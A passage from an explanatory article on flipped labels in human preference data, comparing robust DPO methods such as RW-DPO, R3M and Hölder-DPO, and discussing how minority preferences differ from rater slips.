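Luo and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, this method recovers the direction of the preferences and finds the flips on clear enough pairs, even when the share of flips stays constant as the data grow. For the result to hold, the first fit has to point in roughly the right direction. The proof doesn't cover the settings they used for language models.

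They also tested how well several methods locate the flips in the simulations where flips occurred only at gaps of at least 3.5. One method, PLC-DPO, uses the gap's size to estimate whether a record is clean, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

| Method | Flips found | Correct records flagged | Flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weights | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
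| Trimming | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Penalised shifts, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |

When flips could occur at gaps as small as 1.5, the reliability weights found only 70% of them. Locating the flips added almost nothing to the accuracy of the fit, since the exact mixture, which flags nothing, estimated the direction of the preferences with an error of 0.093, against 0.092 for the reliability weights. Every method also had clean labels for tuning, which a company with only noisy records would not have.

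Luo and colleagues also tested RW-DPO on a Qwen language model with the UltraFeedback dataset. Against the chatbot trained on clean labels, RW-DPO won 53.4% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped and 55.1% when 30% were, while plain DPO fell from 45.9% to 34.5%. But RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels. Of the labels it flagged, 24% had actually been flipped at the 10% flip rate and 50% at the 30% rate.

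These flags are too unreliable to use for correcting labels. At the 10% flip rate, RW-DPO correctly flagged 3.1% of all records and wrongly flagged another 9.7%. Reversing every flagged label would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to 16.6%. Discarding the flagged records would lower it to 7.9%. With the settings Luo and colleagues chose for the language model, no weight can fall below 0.54, so the method discounts suspicious records but never reverses them.

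Finding flips probably doesn't explain the high win rates. PLC-DPO averaged 54.0% against RW-DPO's 54.1%, although its corrections landed on flipped records no more often than chance. At the 30% flip rate, RW-DPO was also worse than plain DPO at predicting clean held-out preferences (61.2% correct against 65.3%). Both methods may simply push the chatbot further from its starting point. More training helped in this setup, since a second pass through the clean data raised plain DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50%.

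### Clean labels and real slips

Methods that judge each record separately can do harm when there are no errors to correct, as can corrections that assume a single flip rate. In simulations without flips by Luo and colleagues, plain DPO had a relative error of 0.162, compared with 0.178 for reliability weights, 0.250 for PLC-DPO and 0.466 for penalised shifts. Xu and colleagues found similar harm on unaltered Golden HH data, where the win rate was 87.0% for plain DPO, 77.3% for the unbiased correction and 70.5% for ROPO, which discounts suspicious records. Label smoothing and FA-DPO did slightly better than plain DPO on Golden HH, and on UltraFeedback all the robust DPO methods came within 1.4 points of plain DPO.

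In most of these tests, the mistakes are labels flipped by a program. UltraFeedback's original labels also come from AI feedback, so tests on it contain no human misclicks.

Training on human choices without adding any flips comes closest to a test on real slips. Bukharin and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B on summaries of Reddit posts and on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dataset. With Claude 3 as the judge, R3M's win rate against the starting model was 62.1% on summaries and 64.1% on conversations, compared with 57.7% and 59.9% for plain DPO. Each figure comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of nearly two points, so the gains are encouraging but not conclusive. R3M gave a shift to 10.8% of the summary pairs and 1.2% of the conversation pairs, and Claude 3 agreed with the human label less often on those pairs than on the rest.

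Fujisawa and colleagues also analysed Anthropic's HH dataset and estimated that about 25% of its labels were flipped, twenty times the share that R3M shifted. Neither figure measures how often raters slipped, because R3M's share depends on the penalty and the Hölder estimate rises when a dataset mixes easy pairs with close ones. Removing the records that Hölder-DPO flagged improved the win rates of every method they tried, so those records were unhelpful for training. But neither study could check which choices the raters themselves would have taken back.

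### A mistake or a minority preference?

All these methods look for answers that contradict the fitted model. Such an answer may be a slip, but the rater may also have unusual preferences, or the model may be wrong.

Some of the records that Hölder-DPO removed from the HH data may not be mistakes. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine. Both replies offer to help, and the rater preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a flipped label because the other reply is more helpful. But the dataset also covers harmlessness, and the rater may well have deliberately chosen the less harmful reply.

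Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Hölder-DPO, treats the majority opinion as the truth and deviations from it as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language but potentially harmful where people are forming opinions. In the earlier example, 85% of raters prefer short answers, 15% prefer long ones, and nobody slips. A plain fit gives a gap of 1.73 and predicts the split correctly. A mixture with a flip rate of 15% treats every minority choice as a slip, and its estimated gap grows without limit, as does the gap under Hölder-DPO with $k = 2$. A chatbot trained with either method would learn that everyone strongly prefers short answers.

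If the model is wrong, the correct answers look like mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has learned to trust confident advice, and a food scientist keeps marking its confident advice about rice as dangerous. A redescending loss would give the scientist's labels almost no weight, and a method that reverses labels would use them to train the chatbot to be more confident. Luo and colleagues note that even a minority of flips can cause this if the flips depend on the content of the answers. The first fit then points in the wrong direction, and the later steps stay close to it. In their simulations, when 40% of the labels were flipped and the flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, every method's estimate was nearly 60 degrees off.

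Choice records alone can't show which labels are mistakes. A model that treats every label as correct fits exactly as well as one with the opposite values that treats every label as reversed. RW-DPO arrives at the first model only because it penalizes reversals and starts training from the labels as recorded.

### What extra information can settle

More than one answer per pair shows whether people agree. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use the share of votes $q$ for an answer and train against the least favourable share within

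$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. If four out of five raters chose an answer, the chatbot agrees with them and $\rho$ is 0.1, training proceeds as if only 67% had chosen it. This discourages confidence on pairs where raters are divided. With a single answer, $q$ is 0 or 1, the adjustment disappears, and the method reduces to plain DPO.

A split vote doesn't show why someone disagreed. If all raters strongly prefer the same answer but 5% of their choices are flipped by mistake, five raters will split four to one in favour of that answer 20% of the time. If nobody slips but 15% of raters prefer the other answer, the same split will occur 39% of the time. A four-to-one vote is therefore only about twice as likely with a real minority of this size as with these slips.

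Knowing who made each choice helps more, because a rater's tastes recur across their choices while slips are scattered. If the same few raters keep choosing the long answer, they probably like long answers. But the model has to let raters differ in their values as well as in how careful they are. Luo and colleagues mention an older method, Crowd-BT, that gives each rater a single reliability weight. If most pairs differed mainly in length, a rater who always preferred long answers would get a weight near 0, and the learner would count each of their choices as its opposite.

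Asking the same rater again separates slips from stable preferences. Suppose the rater has a strong preference and 5% of answers are flipped independently. If the rater repeats a surprising answer, the odds that they meant it rise by a factor of 19, and if they change it, the odds that it was a slip rise by the same factor. In the Qwen experiment at a 10% flip rate, RW-DPO flagged about 2,500 of the 19,852 records. Repeating only those questions would take much less work than repeating them all, but it could find at most about 600 of the roughly 2,000 flips. If the software stored response times, they could help find some of the flips that the model missed.

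A repeated answer doesn't show whether the rater is right, since someone with a false belief about rice will give the same answer twice. A human reviewer can check the facts and see that the rater in the cocaine example was probably applying a different standard. Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the records the model did not flag, because otherwise they would never see the mistakes that both the rater and the model made.
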